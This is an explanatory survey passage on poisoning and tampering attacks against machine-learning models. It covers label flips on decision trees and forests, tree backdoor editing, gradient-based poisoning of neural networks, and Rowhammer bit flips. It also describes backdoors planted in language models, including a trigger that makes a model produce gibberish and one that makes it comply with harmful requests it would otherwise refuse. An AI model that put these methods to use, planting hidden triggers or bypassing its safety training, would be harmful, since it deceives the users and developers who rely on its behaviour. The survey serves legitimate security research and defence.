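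Later experiments often used random forests. A random forest contains many trees, each trained on a random part of the examples and features, and typically classifies an input by majority vote. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, flipped labels in four data sets and found that accuracy fell further as they flipped more labels. Calzavara and his co-authors consider it unrealistic to assume, as this study does, that an attacker can alter 10 to 30 per cent of the training set.

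Other forests have lost very little accuracy. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, flipping 20 per cent of the labels of handwritten digits lowered a forest's accuracy by 0.75 percentage points, to 94 per cent, while flipping only 5 per cent lowered a linear support vector machine's accuracy by 2.75 points.

This resistance is unsurprising if flips are random. If an attacker flips each label in a leaf of 20 positives with a probability of 20 per cent, and the splits stay the same, the chance that negatives end up in the majority is less than one in 1,000. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip needs just 11 flips to reverse that leaf, and may need only one to change a split.

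### Predictions that provably survive

Drews and his co-authors proved that poisoning cannot change some predictions, however unstable the tree is. They assume that an attacker has added up to n examples to the training set and that nobody knows which ones. The clean training set is then the current one with at most n examples removed. If the trees trained on all of these possible sets give an input the same class, the attacker cannot have changed that prediction.

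Retraining on every reduced training set is feasible only for very small datasets. Their example has 13 points on a line, seven white and six black. The best split puts seven white and two black points on the left and four black points on the right. Checking whether removing up to two points can change the class of an input at 5 requires training 92 trees. With 1,000 points and up to ten removals, it would require about 10²³ trees.

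Their program, Antidote, analyzes all the reduced sets at once without listing them. It stores the current examples and the number that may be removed, and computes a range for each quantity the learner would calculate. On the left side of the example, the share of white points is 7/9. After two removals it can be as low as 5/7, if both removed points are white, or as high as 1, if both are black, so white keeps the majority in every case.

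Antidote also calculates a range for the impurity that each possible split would leave. It finds the split with the lowest worst-case impurity and keeps every other split that might do at least as well. For each of these splits, it keeps only the training examples that fall on the same side as the input, then repeats the procedure at the next level. It skips branches that the input never reaches, which saves a great deal of computation. If every path the input might take leads to the same class, the proof is complete.

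A failed proof is inconclusive, because the computed ranges can be wider than the true ones. Much of this imprecision comes from describing several cases together. Suppose nine training points remain, one of which may have to be removed, the input's value is 4, and the tree could split at either 3 or 4. Either split leaves five points on the input's side, with one possible removal. A single description that covers both splits has to include all nine points and allow five removals.

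Keeping the cases separate avoids this loss but takes more time and memory. On black-and-white images of the digits 1 and 7, with three-level trees and 64 possible removals, separate cases gave proofs for 52 of 100 test digits and took 32 seconds on average. Merged cases gave proofs for only 15, in under a second each.

The five data sets were measurements of iris flowers, two collections of breast tumour data, and two versions of the digit images. For greyscale digits, two-level trees classified 97.6 per cent of the test images correctly. Antidote proved that 38 out of 100 of these predictions would stay the same with up to 64 poisoned images among the 13,007 training images, or about 0.5 per cent. For one image of a 7, a proof covering up to 192 poisoned images, and so about 10⁴³² possible training sets, took about 90 seconds. With three-level trees, however, the separate-case method exceeded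 its one-hour limit on every greyscale digit, even when at most 0.05 per cent of the training images could be poisoned.

These proofs say nothing about label flips, which change the balance in a leaf faster than removals do. A leaf with four positives and one negative keeps its positive majority after any two removals, but two flips can leave two positives against three negatives. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, extended Antidote to flips and to training examples that may be missing. For label flips, the share of test predictions that they could prove safe was:

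| Labels that may be wrong | Drug Consumption (1,262 training examples) | COMPAS (4,629) | Adult (32,561) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94.5% | 71.5% | 72.9% |
| 0.2% | 94.5% | 47.8% | 70.2% |
| 0.4% | 92.1% | 20.6% | 34.8% |
| 1% | 7.1% | 3.0% | Out of memory |

COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants in the United States, and the tree predicts who will reoffend. It is right only 64 per cent of the time. Its first split separates the classes poorly, and Meyer and her co-authors think this explains the low rates.

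The rates also differed between groups of people. When 0.4 per cent of the labels might be wrong, they could prove 50.4 per cent of the predictions for White women safe and none of those for Black people. Loose ranges alone could produce such a gap, but random changes to the data also changed more predictions for Black people than for White people, so the gap seems to come at least partly from the data.

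### Timber

Timber searches for the most damaging label flips. The attacker knows the training data, the algorithm and its settings, but can only flip labels. As with support vector machines, there are far too many combinations of flips to try them all. A greedy attacker trains a new tree for each possible flip, keeps the flip that lowers accuracy most, and starts the next round. With 5,000 examples and 500 flips, this still requires training up to 2.5 million trees.

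Timber finds the same flips as the greedy search but retrains less of the tree. The learner already calculates the gain of every possible split. With little extra computation, it can also calculate the four possible gains after a flip, as in the table for the 11 examples. Timber compares these gains to identify the stable examples at each branching point, meaning those whose flip would not change which split is chosen.

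To test a flip, the attacker follows the example down from the root to the first branching point where it is not stable, and retrains the tree only from there. If 400 of 1,000 training examples reach that point, the retraining uses only those 400.

This saves time because most flips have only local effects. The root split depends on the entire training set, so one label seldom changes it. Splits further down depend on fewer examples, so a flip is more likely to change them. A faster version of Timber tests the quickest flips first and ends each round at the first one that lowers accuracy. For a random forest, the attacker marks the stable examples in every tree and measures the accuracy of the forest as a whole.

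Flipping 10 per cent of the labels in Spambase, a collection of spam and legitimate mail, took almost seven hours with greedy search, just over three hours with Timber and 15 minutes with early stopping. On Musk2, which describes molecules, the greedy search did not finish in ten hours, while Timber took one hour and 41 minutes. On the smallest data set, Timber was slightly slower than the greedy search.

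The victims were forests of 7 to 15 trees. Calzavara and his co-authors measured the damage mainly by the F1 score, which combines the share of positives that the classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. A perfect classifier scores 1. They also tested two defences on the poisoned data. Nearest-neighbour relabelling gives a training example the label of the most similar examples if enough of them agree, and bagging trains many forests on small subsets of the data and lets them vote. With 10 per cent of the labels flipped, the F1 scores were:

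| Data set | Clean | After Timber | With relabelling | With bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast-Cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The design of the experiment explains much of the collapse on Musk2. The attacker flipped only positive labels, and the positives appear to be the smaller class, with 15 per cent of the examples. A budget of 10 per cent of all labels would therefore be enough to flip about two thirds of the positives. Accuracy fell only from 96 to 88 per cent, but that is hardly better than the 85 per cent from labelling everything negative.

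Knowing how the trees grow helped the attacker, but less than these figures suggest. A general-purpose attack that chose labels by an entropy score, without using the forest, lowered the F1 score on Musk2 to 0.49. Timber's early-stopping version lowered it to 0.34, further than the full search did. Both versions are greedy, and taking the most damaging flip in each round doesn't guarantee the most damaging set of flips.

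Each defence recovered an average of 0.15 in F1 score and left a loss of 0.16 or 0.17. Calzavara and his co-authors chose both defences' settings to give the best F1 score on validation data, so an ordinary operator might do worse. Recovery was almost complete on Breast-Cancer, where a single split achieves an F1 score of 0.95. When the classes are so distinct, most of a mislabelled example's neighbours probably still have the right label. On Musk2, so many positives were flipped that the neighbours of a false negative are probably often false negatives too.

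### Boosted trees

Many industrial classifiers use gradient boosting instead of a random forest. Gradient boosting grows trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Timber doesn't extend to these classifiers, because it saves computation by retraining a small part of each tree and leaving the rest unchanged.

In the simplest form of boosting, each leaf predicts the average of its labels, and the next tree learns the remaining errors. A leaf with four examples labelled 1 and one labelled 0 predicts 0.8, which leaves errors of 0.2 on each of the four and −0.8 on the fifth. If the attacker changes one label from 1 to 0, the leaf predicts 0.6, and the errors become 0.4 on three examples and −0.6 on two, so the next tree's target changes for all five. That tree may then choose different splits, which changes the targets for the tree after it.

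Calzavara and his co-authors left boosting to future work. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) takes a different approach and tests poisoning on a boosted malware classifier trained on EMBER, a public collection of features from Windows programs. The attacker doesn't know which examples are in the training set, and adds modified programs that make up to 10 per cent of it. The paper measures how much malware the retrained classifier detects when it raises false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless programs. With one of the tools for modifying programs, modified malware did more damage than modified harmless software.

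Such tools are designed to get a program past a detector. They do not calculate how a new example will affect the sequence of trees, so the results show that poisoning can harm a boosted classifier, but not how bad the worst case is.

### Altering a finished tree

An attacker who changes the class stored in one leaf of a trained tree affects only the inputs that reach that leaf. A full tree with ten levels of splits has 1,024 leaves, so if inputs are spread evenly, each leaf receives about 0.1 per cent of them.

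A threshold near the root affects far more inputs. Raising it from 10 to 11 redirects only the inputs whose feature lies between those values, but flipping its sign bit changes 10 to −10. If the feature is never negative, every input then goes to the right-hand branch. In the ten-level tree, this sends half of the inputs into a branch that the learner grew from other examples. If the classes are equally common and that branch does no better than guessing on these inputs, a quarter of all inputs get the wrong class. Each level further down halves the number of inputs affected.

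When poisoned training data causes a bad split in a tree, the learner partly compensates, because it fits the branches below the split to the examples that reach them. If an attacker instead alters a threshold in the trained tree, the branches below don't change, and they receive inputs they were never fitted to.

A random forest tolerates many such changes. If 12 of 15 trees vote for the right class, an attacker has to change five votes to reverse the decision. Changing one vote reverses it only when the split is 8 to 7. This protection depends on each tree having exactly one vote, but some forests average class shares stored in the leaves, and boosted classifiers add up leaf values. As with the stored coefficients of a support vector machine, inverting the highest exponent bit of one of these values can make it outweigh all the other trees for any input that reaches the leaf, unless the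 program checks its stored values.

Attackers can also edit a tree to plant a backdoor. Huang, Zhao and Huang (2020), in *Embedding and Extraction of Knowledge in Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, studied rules that assign an input to a chosen class whenever certain features fall within set ranges. In their digit example, a white patch near the bottom right corner makes the classifier label any image as an 8.

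An attacker can plant such a rule by finding every path that an input with the trigger could follow and changing the class at the end of each. But ordinary inputs may follow the same paths and would then get the wrong class, so Huang, Zhao and Huang add branching points that separate the trigger's narrow range of values from the rest. This adds nodes to the tree rather than only changing its stored numbers. In a forest, the attacker only needs to control more than half of the trees.

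They also tried adding examples with the trigger to the training data and retraining until the tree learned the rule. They could not guarantee that this would work, because each round of retraining might rearrange the tree. Direct editing is guaranteed to work for a single tree and takes polynomial time, while recovering an unknown planted rule is NP-hard. A defender may therefore need far more computation than the attacker. EKiML, a tool described in *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), supports both ways of planting a rule and can search a tree or forest for one.

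Editing a tree file requires write access. An attacker with physical access to the device can instead disturb the hardware while the classifier runs. *BarkBeetle* (2025) describes an attack that briefly disturbs the chip's voltage to cause faults at chosen nodes of a decision tree. The attacker observes how the tree's answers change in order to copy it, so the paper doesn't show how much such faults could reduce accuracy. A single successful fault often took several attempts. According to the paper, Rowhammer is a possible alternative but would probably take considerably longer on newer memory chips.

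## Neural networks and poisoned training data, from 2017

A neural network, unlike a decision tree, usually responds smoothly to its training data, so an attacker can try to improve a poisoned example in small steps, as in the gradient attack on support vector machines. But the calculation behind that attack fails for networks, and two papers in 2017 proposed workarounds. Later work found that the difficulty of poisoning a network depends heavily on the attacker's aim. Lowering overall accuracy requires poisoning a sizeable share of the training data, while a few hundred examples can plant a behaviour that appears only with a chosen trigger.

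### Why the bilevel problem is harder for a network

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to it. Training starts from random weights and uses gradient descent. Each step computes how the loss changes with each weight, usually on a small batch of examples, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

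The attack on support vector machines assumes that the learner has reached an exact optimum, because the attacker uses the optimality conditions to calculate how the parameters respond to the data. Deep networks rarely get close enough, since training often stops early. There may also be no single optimum. For example, the smallest two-layer network multiplies its input by a weight a and the result by a weight b. If the correct overall factor is 1, then a = b = 1 and a = 2 with b = 0.5 both fit perfectly. The random starting weights determine which solution training reaches. The attacker would have to invert the matrix of second derivatives, but it has no inverse at any of these solutions.

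The size of this matrix is another obstacle. For a network with 450,000 weights, a modest number, it has about 2 × 10¹¹ entries and takes up some 800 gigabytes at four bytes each. The time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights, and the attacker must retrain the network and repeat the calculation each time the poisoned example changes.

### Differentiating back through training

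Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, do without the optimality conditions. They treat training as a fixed number T of gradient steps, each of which computes new weights from the old weights and the data:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇O(D, wₜ)

Here O is the training objective and η is the step size. The attacker calculates how the loss on validation data depends on the final weights, then works backwards through the training steps. For each step, the attacker calculates how the poisoned example directly affected the weights, and how a change in the weights before the step would affect the weights after it. The attacker then scales each direct effect by the effects of the later steps and adds up the results to find which way to move the poisoned example.

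The nearest-mean classifier shows how this works. Its negative class had examples at 1, 2 and 3 and a planted one at 20, with a mean of 6.5. Suppose the learner finds this mean by gradient descent, moving half of the remaining distance at each step. Raising the planted example by 1 raises the mean by 0.25. Each step therefore adds 0.125 to the learner's estimate, and half of the change from earlier steps carries over. After three steps the total effect is 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125, or about 0.22, so the attacker has a good approximation to the exact answer of 0.25 while training is still far from finished.

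Storing the weights from every training step would take too much memory for a large network, so Muñoz-González and colleagues recover them by running the updates in reverse. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of steps, T, which was between 60 and 200 in most experiments.

The first attack targeted a network with ten hidden units, trained on only 100 examples of spam and legitimate mail. When the attacker controlled 15 per cent of the training data, the network's error rose to as much as 25 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for two linear classifiers. On ransomware data, the network seemed as vulnerable as the linear classifiers.

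The attack had much less effect on a convolutional network, a type designed for images, with more than 450,000 weights. The network learned to distinguish the handwritten digits 1, 5 and 6 from 1,000 images. Ten poisoned images barely increased its error, while ten images optimized against logistic regression raised that classifier's error from 2 to 4.3 per cent. These images had no effect on the convolutional network. Since the attacker controlled less than 1 per cent of the data, this small test could not show whether deep networks resist poisoning or whether the attack was too weak.

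### Influence functions

The other approach of 2017, in Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, keeps the optimality conditions but uses them as an approximation. An influence function estimates how the trained parameters would change if one training example changed very slightly, without retraining. For a poisoned example with features x_p and label y_p, among n training examples, the estimate is the same derivative that Mei and Zhu used for convex learners:

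dw/dx_p = −(1/n) H⁻¹ · ∂²ℓ(x_p, y_p; w)/∂w∂x_p

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, averaged over the training set, with a small constant added to its diagonal. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) omits the factor 1/n from the formula. Omitting it doesn't change the direction in which the attacker moves the example.

The last factor measures how the example's pull on the weights changes as the example moves. The same pull moves the weights further where the training loss is flat than where it curves steeply, so H⁻¹ is needed to convert a pull into a distance.

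The attacker needs only the product of H⁻¹ and the gradient of the validation loss, not H⁻¹ itself. Conjugate gradients, a standard method, finds this product by repeatedly multiplying H by a vector. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as calculating the gradient at two slightly different sets of weights, and the attacker never has to store H.

The formula is reliable only for small changes around a true optimum. A deep network may not be at one, and retraining it from different random weights may lead to a different solution. The constant added to the diagonal makes the matrix invertible in cases like the two-weight network, but the result then depends partly on that constant. Lu, Kamath and Yu cite Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), who found influence functions inaccurate for neural networks.

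Koh and Liang's own poisoning attack avoided most of these difficulties. As Muñoz-González and colleagues describe it, they kept all the layers before the last fixed and attacked a logistic classifier trained on the features from those layers. This makes the inner problem convex again. The attack applies when a victim downloads a network and retrains only its last layer, but it doesn't show what would happen if the victim trained the whole network on the poisoned data.

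### How much accuracy an attacker can remove

Lu, Kamath and Yu trained whole networks on full image collections. Their attack, TGDA, alternates between training the victim and improving the poisoned images. In each round it applies much the same formula as an influence function, but to the victim's current weights, so it doesn't wait for training to finish. A second network generates all the poisoned images together, whereas earlier attacks optimized them one by one. The attacker changes only the images, not their labels.

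They added poisoned images equal to 3 per cent of the training set. For the MNIST digits, the loss of accuracy in percentage points, and the time needed to compute the attack, were:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Label flips | Back-gradient attack | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 (27 hours) | 2.79 (1.1 hours) |
| Three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 (239 hours) | 1.50 (15 hours) |
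| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 (2,153 hours) | 1.11 (75 hours) |

The back-gradient attack took 90 days of computing to reduce the convolutional network's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. It had looked much stronger in 2017, partly because the training sets were small. Lu and colleagues found that its effect shrinks as the training set grows, even when the poisoned share stays at 3 per cent.

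TGDA was more damaging on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a much deeper network, by 5.54 percentage points from 94.95 per cent. The number of errors more than doubled, both for ResNet-18 and for the convolutional network on digits, which some users might not accept even though the losses are small relative to the clean accuracy.

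In a limited test, the attacker did not need to know the victim's design. Images optimized against the convolutional network lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 3.22 points and of the three-layer network by 1.47, about as much as images optimized against those classifiers did. Images optimized against the simpler classifiers transferred poorly.

Wrong labels alone do very little harm to networks. When Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled digits as there were clean ones, the two networks lost only 0.1 and 0.07 points. They note that Rolnick, Veit and colleagues had reported in 2017 that deep learning tolerates massive label noise. The right label is still the most common when errors are scattered, as with the chance errors that Angluin and Laird studied. If half of the images of a 3 are labelled correctly and the rest have random wrong labels, "3" is still nine times as common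 as any other label.

This explanation holds only if the errors are scattered across different labels. Lu and colleagues also describe a fixed rule that replaces each digit y with 10 − y, so that every mislabelled 3 becomes a 7. With equal numbers of clean and mislabelled images, images of a 3 would be labelled "3" and "7" equally often, and accuracy should fall much further. They don't say which rule they used in this test, but the tiny losses in accuracy suggest random labels. The result is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who coordinates the errors.

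### Parameters that poisoned data cannot reach

A small loss of accuracy could mean that networks resist poisoning or that nobody has found the best attack. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, compared poisoning with changing the weights directly. A direct change half as large as the convolutional network's weights lowered its accuracy on digits by 24.78 points. Poisoning with TGDA had changed the weights by 74 per cent but lowered accuracy by only 1.11 points. Harmful weights therefore exist closer to the original weights than those TGDA reached, and the question is whether training on poisoned data can produce them.

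Training can settle at the target weights w only if the pulls of the clean and poisoned examples cancel:

g_clean(w) + ε · g_poison(w) = 0

The two terms are average gradients of the loss, and ε is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. For logistic regression, multiplying the gradient for one example by w gives −t/(1 + eᵗ), where t = y(w·x) is positive if the target classifier gets that example right. This quantity can never fall below about −0.278, however extreme the example is. If the average over the clean data is G, and G is positive, then the attacker needs

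ε ≥ G/0.278

No choice of examples can produce w with less poisoned data than that. Without limits on the inputs, the condition is also sufficient for logistic regression. For neural networks, a similar condition is necessary but not sufficient.

Suppose a logistic classifier with one weight, w, and no offset is trained on clean negatives at −2 and −1 and clean positives at 1 and 2. The target w = −1 gets all four wrong. G is about 1.25, so the attacker would have to add 4.5 times as many examples as there are clean ones, or 18. But w = −0.05 also gets all four wrong, and the attacker can produce it by adding a single positive example at about −7.7. The threshold limits an attacker who needs particular parameters, but one who only wants errors may find an easier target.

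Lu and colleagues used this idea in a new attack, Gradient Canceling. The attacker first overwrites the weights of a copy of the victim to find a harmful target, then adjusts the pixels of the poisoned images until their gradients come as close as possible to cancelling those of the clean data. The victim trains from scratch on both. The losses of accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Network and data | TGDA, 3% added | Gradient Canceling, 3% | Gradient Canceling, 10% | Gradient Canceling, 100% | Weights overwritten directly |
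|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 1.50 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 20.03 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 1.11 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 24.78 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.54 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 21.69 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 4.42 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 24.77 |

The thresholds for these targets were between 0.98 and 2.48, so reaching them would have required roughly as many poisoned images as clean ones, or more. Poisoning at 3 per cent was too little to reach the targets, but the convolutional network still lost almost nine times as much accuracy as it did under TGDA. Much of the apparent resistance in 2022 was therefore due to weak attacks.

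Some of the new attack's strength came from pixel values outside the range found in the clean data, which Lu and colleagues had allowed. When they clipped the values to that range, the convolutional network's loss at 3 per cent poisoning fell from 9.55 to 5.87 points. The attacker also knew the clean training data and the network's design. With those advantages, a few per cent of poisoned images can do serious damage, but they do not make a network useless.

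### When the whole training set is perturbed

A different line of research has made networks almost useless by altering all of their training images. The usual purpose is to stop others from training a good classifier on published photographs. The person publishing them first adds slight perturbations, and researchers call the resulting images unlearnable examples. One method, by Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), chooses perturbations that make the training loss as small as possible. The network can then tell the classes apart by the perturbations alone, so it learns little about what the photographs show. It fails on ordinary test images because they lack the perturbations.

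Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different shares of images perturbed in this way, and repeated the experiment with a version of their own attack:

| Share of training images perturbed | Accuracy, Huang and Ma's method | Accuracy, modified TGDA |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95% | 94.95% |
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.22% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.80% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 91.85% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 85.77% |
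| 100% | 19.93% | 16.65% |

Random guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy. Most of the fall in accuracy happens as the share of perturbed training images rises from 80 to 100 per cent, which is consistent with the modest effects of adding a few poisoned images. The perturbations don't help the network classify unperturbed images. As long as a fifth of the training images are clean, the network has to learn real features to classify them, and those features also work on test images.

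The table doesn't include a network trained on the clean images alone, so the loss of 8 points at 80 per cent may come mostly from having only a fifth as many useful images rather than from harm done by the others.

An attacker who can only add data cannot reach the last row, because some clean images always remain. The publisher of an entire data set can reach it, but the protection may not last. Lu and colleagues cite Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2022), who criticize such perturbations for giving "a false sense of security".

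### Targeted errors and backdoors

Poisoning a network to lower its overall accuracy takes a lot of computation, and any test on clean data will show the drop, while a few targeted errors may go unnoticed. By 2022, researchers had studied targeted attacks on networks extensively, but Lu and colleagues found hardly any systematic work on attacks that lower overall accuracy.

Muñoz-González and colleagues had already shown the difference with a logistic classifier for all ten digits. The attacker wanted the classifier to read 8s as 3s and had no preference about the other digits. Adding fewer than 40 poisoned images to 1,000 raised the error on 8s from about 20 to 50 per cent. The error on 3s rose slightly, and the other digits were hardly affected.

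A backdoor lets the attacker choose after training which inputs the network will misclassify. In *BadNets* (2017), the first backdoor paper, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg considered the supply chain through which users obtain trained networks. An attacker who controls the training can add a small pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training images and assign those images any label. The network learns to associate the trigger with that label. The attacker therefore needs access to the training data and, later, to the inputs that will carry the trigger.

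An attacker can also plant a backdoor without running the training, by placing examples in someone else's training set, and large networks increasingly learn from data that nobody has checked.

### Training data from the open web

Some large image collections are distributed as lists of web links. Each user downloads the images separately, possibly years after the list was compiled. If a web address has changed owners in the meantime, the new owner decides which image the user receives, and the list shows no sign of the change.

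Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied such openings in *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*. They also considered Wikipedia, which anyone can edit and many developers use for training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that Carlini's group estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text.

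Access of this kind would matter less if the attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data. Earlier research on language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, had assumed a share such as 0.1 per cent. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, which are words or word fragments. At the average length of the poisoned documents in Souly's study, 0.1 per cent of those tokens would make up about 155,000 documents.

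### The 250-document study

Souly and colleagues, who included researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the training data or a certain number of documents. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard training sets had about 20 tokens for each parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the data. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smallest models and used three random seeds for each setting, which made 72 models in total.

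The backdoor was a trigger phrase that made the model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers had the trained models continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger increased perplexity by more than 50.

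The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. If the attacker had needed the same share for the largest model as for the smallest, the attack would have required about 5,400 documents.

The poisoned language models wrote normally when the trigger phrase was absent. This result therefore does not suggest that 250 bad examples could make an image classifier or a spam filter unreliable on ordinary inputs.

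The pattern held for other backdoors. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. This task is closer to classification, since the model either refuses or complies. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attacker needed. Experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same result.

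### When the number matters and when the share does

A linear example suggests why clean data dilute a backdoor so little. A logistic classifier has one extra feature, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Clean examples contribute nothing to the gradient for that feature's weight, so only poisoned examples change it. If an input scores −2 without the trigger, the trigger's weight must exceed 2 to reverse the decision. If the classifier is trained on one example at a time with a step size of 0.1, and the other weights stay fixed, about 29 poisoned copies of that input labelled positive are enough, however many clean examples come between them.

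In an attack on overall accuracy, clean examples counteract the poisoned ones because both concern the same kind of input. Each additional clean image of a 3, for example, is more evidence of what a 3 looks like. The threshold from 2023 is therefore a ratio of poisoned to clean data, so doubling the clean data doubles the number of poisoned examples needed to produce a given set of parameters.

Unlike the linear classifier, a real network has no weight reserved for the trigger. When Souly and colleagues continued to train the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. In the linear classifier it would have stayed at full strength. They also found that the attacker needs more poisoned examples when many of them are in the same batch. They suspect the model has to take a certain number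 of separate training steps on poisoned data, which would fit the linear example, but they did not test this directly.

They also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. They describe the earlier evidence as inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that gibberish backdoors survived these later stages in models of up to 7 billion parameters, although the larger models were trained on less text than is usual for their size. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors persist more often in larger models, but they did not plant theirs during the first stage. An attacker also cannot be sure that a developer will collect the poisoned pages and keep them after filtering. The finding that 250 documents suffice therefore applies to documents already in the training set, one simple behaviour,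 and models of up to 13 billion parameters.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), an early theoretical study, analyses a simplified learner whose training examples are each poisoned with a fixed probability, so the amount of poisoned data is set as a share of the training set. Souly's experiments instead fixed the number of poisoned documents, and the share fell as the training set grew. A theory of their result therefore has to let the probability of poisoning shrink as the training set grows.

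## Bit flips in the stored weights of neural networks, from 2017

Poisoned training data can change a neural network's weights only to a limited extent, because the network is also trained on clean examples. Lu and colleagues did more damage by overwriting the weights directly than with any share of poisoned data they tried. But they could change every weight, whereas an attacker who tampers with a running computer's memory can usually change only a few bits out of many millions. The harm from those few changes depends largely on how the computer stores each number.

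### What one flipped bit does to a number

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, much as in scientific notation. In the 16-bit format, one bit holds the sign, five hold the exponent E, and ten hold the mantissa m, a fraction between 0 and 1. The value is normally

±(1 + m) × 2^(E − 15)

In the 16-bit half-precision format, 0.5 has a fraction m of 0 and an exponent field E of 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the highest exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, which changes the value to 2¹⁵, or 32,768. The 32-bit format has eight exponent bits, and the same flip multiplies the value by 2¹²⁸.

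Many networks run with quantized weights, which are small integers that save memory and time. In a common 8-bit scheme, each layer has a step size, and the computer stores each weight as a whole number of steps between −128 and 127. The highest bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16 and so on down to 1, so one flip can change a weight by at most 128 steps. The step size is usually the layer's largest weight divided by 127, so the largest possible change is about the size of that weight.

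Quantized networks often use a wider number, a 32-bit integer, for the bias that each unit adds to its sum. This integer's scale s is the step size of the weights multiplied by that of the inputs. Inverting bit k of the integer changes the bias by s × 2^k, whatever its value was.

The table shows what happens to a stored 0.5 in each format. It assumes a step size of 0.004 for the weights and 0.02 for the inputs, so s is 0.00008.

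| Format | Bit inverted | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 16-bit floating point | Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |
| 16-bit floating point | Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| 8-bit integer weight | Highest bit | −0.012 |
| 32-bit integer bias | Bit 30 | About 85,900 |
| 32-bit integer bias | Bit 0 | 0.50008 |

Many bits in the bias are dangerous to invert. If the unit's output is an 8-bit number with a step size of 0.02, its whole range is 5.12. Inverting bit 16 changes the bias by 5.24, so inverting any of the top 16 bits can shift the sum by more than that range.

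### Rowhammer and the first attacks

Rowhammer is a physical fault in memory chips, which store each bit as an electric charge and refresh it many times a second. If a program accesses one row of cells often enough, charge leaks faster from neighbouring rows, and some cells there change value before the next refresh. Those rows may hold another program's data, which the first program has no permission to change.

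The first attacks of this kind on neural networks aimed to make the network choose a different class, not to lower its overall accuracy. In *Fault Injection Attack on Deep Neural Network* (Yannan Liu and others, 2017), the attacker does this by changing a single bias, according to *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019). A bias in the last layer adds directly to the score of one class, so a large enough increase makes the network choose that class.

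At that time, researchers generally thought it was hard to ruin a network's overall accuracy by changing its parameters. Networks keep working when engineers remove many of their weights or add noise to the rest. In one experiment by Qin and others, random errors in 2,600 of 2.5 million parameters reduced an image classifier's accuracy by no more than 5 per cent.

### Single flips in floating-point networks

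Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, looked for the most damaging single bit flip instead of the average effect of many flips. They studied 19 image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point parameters. For the eight smallest, which classify handwritten digits, they inverted every bit of every parameter in turn and measured the accuracy each time. Doing this for the largest network, which has 138 million parameters, would have taken about 942 days, so in the bigger networks they tested only samples and the bits most likely to cause damage.

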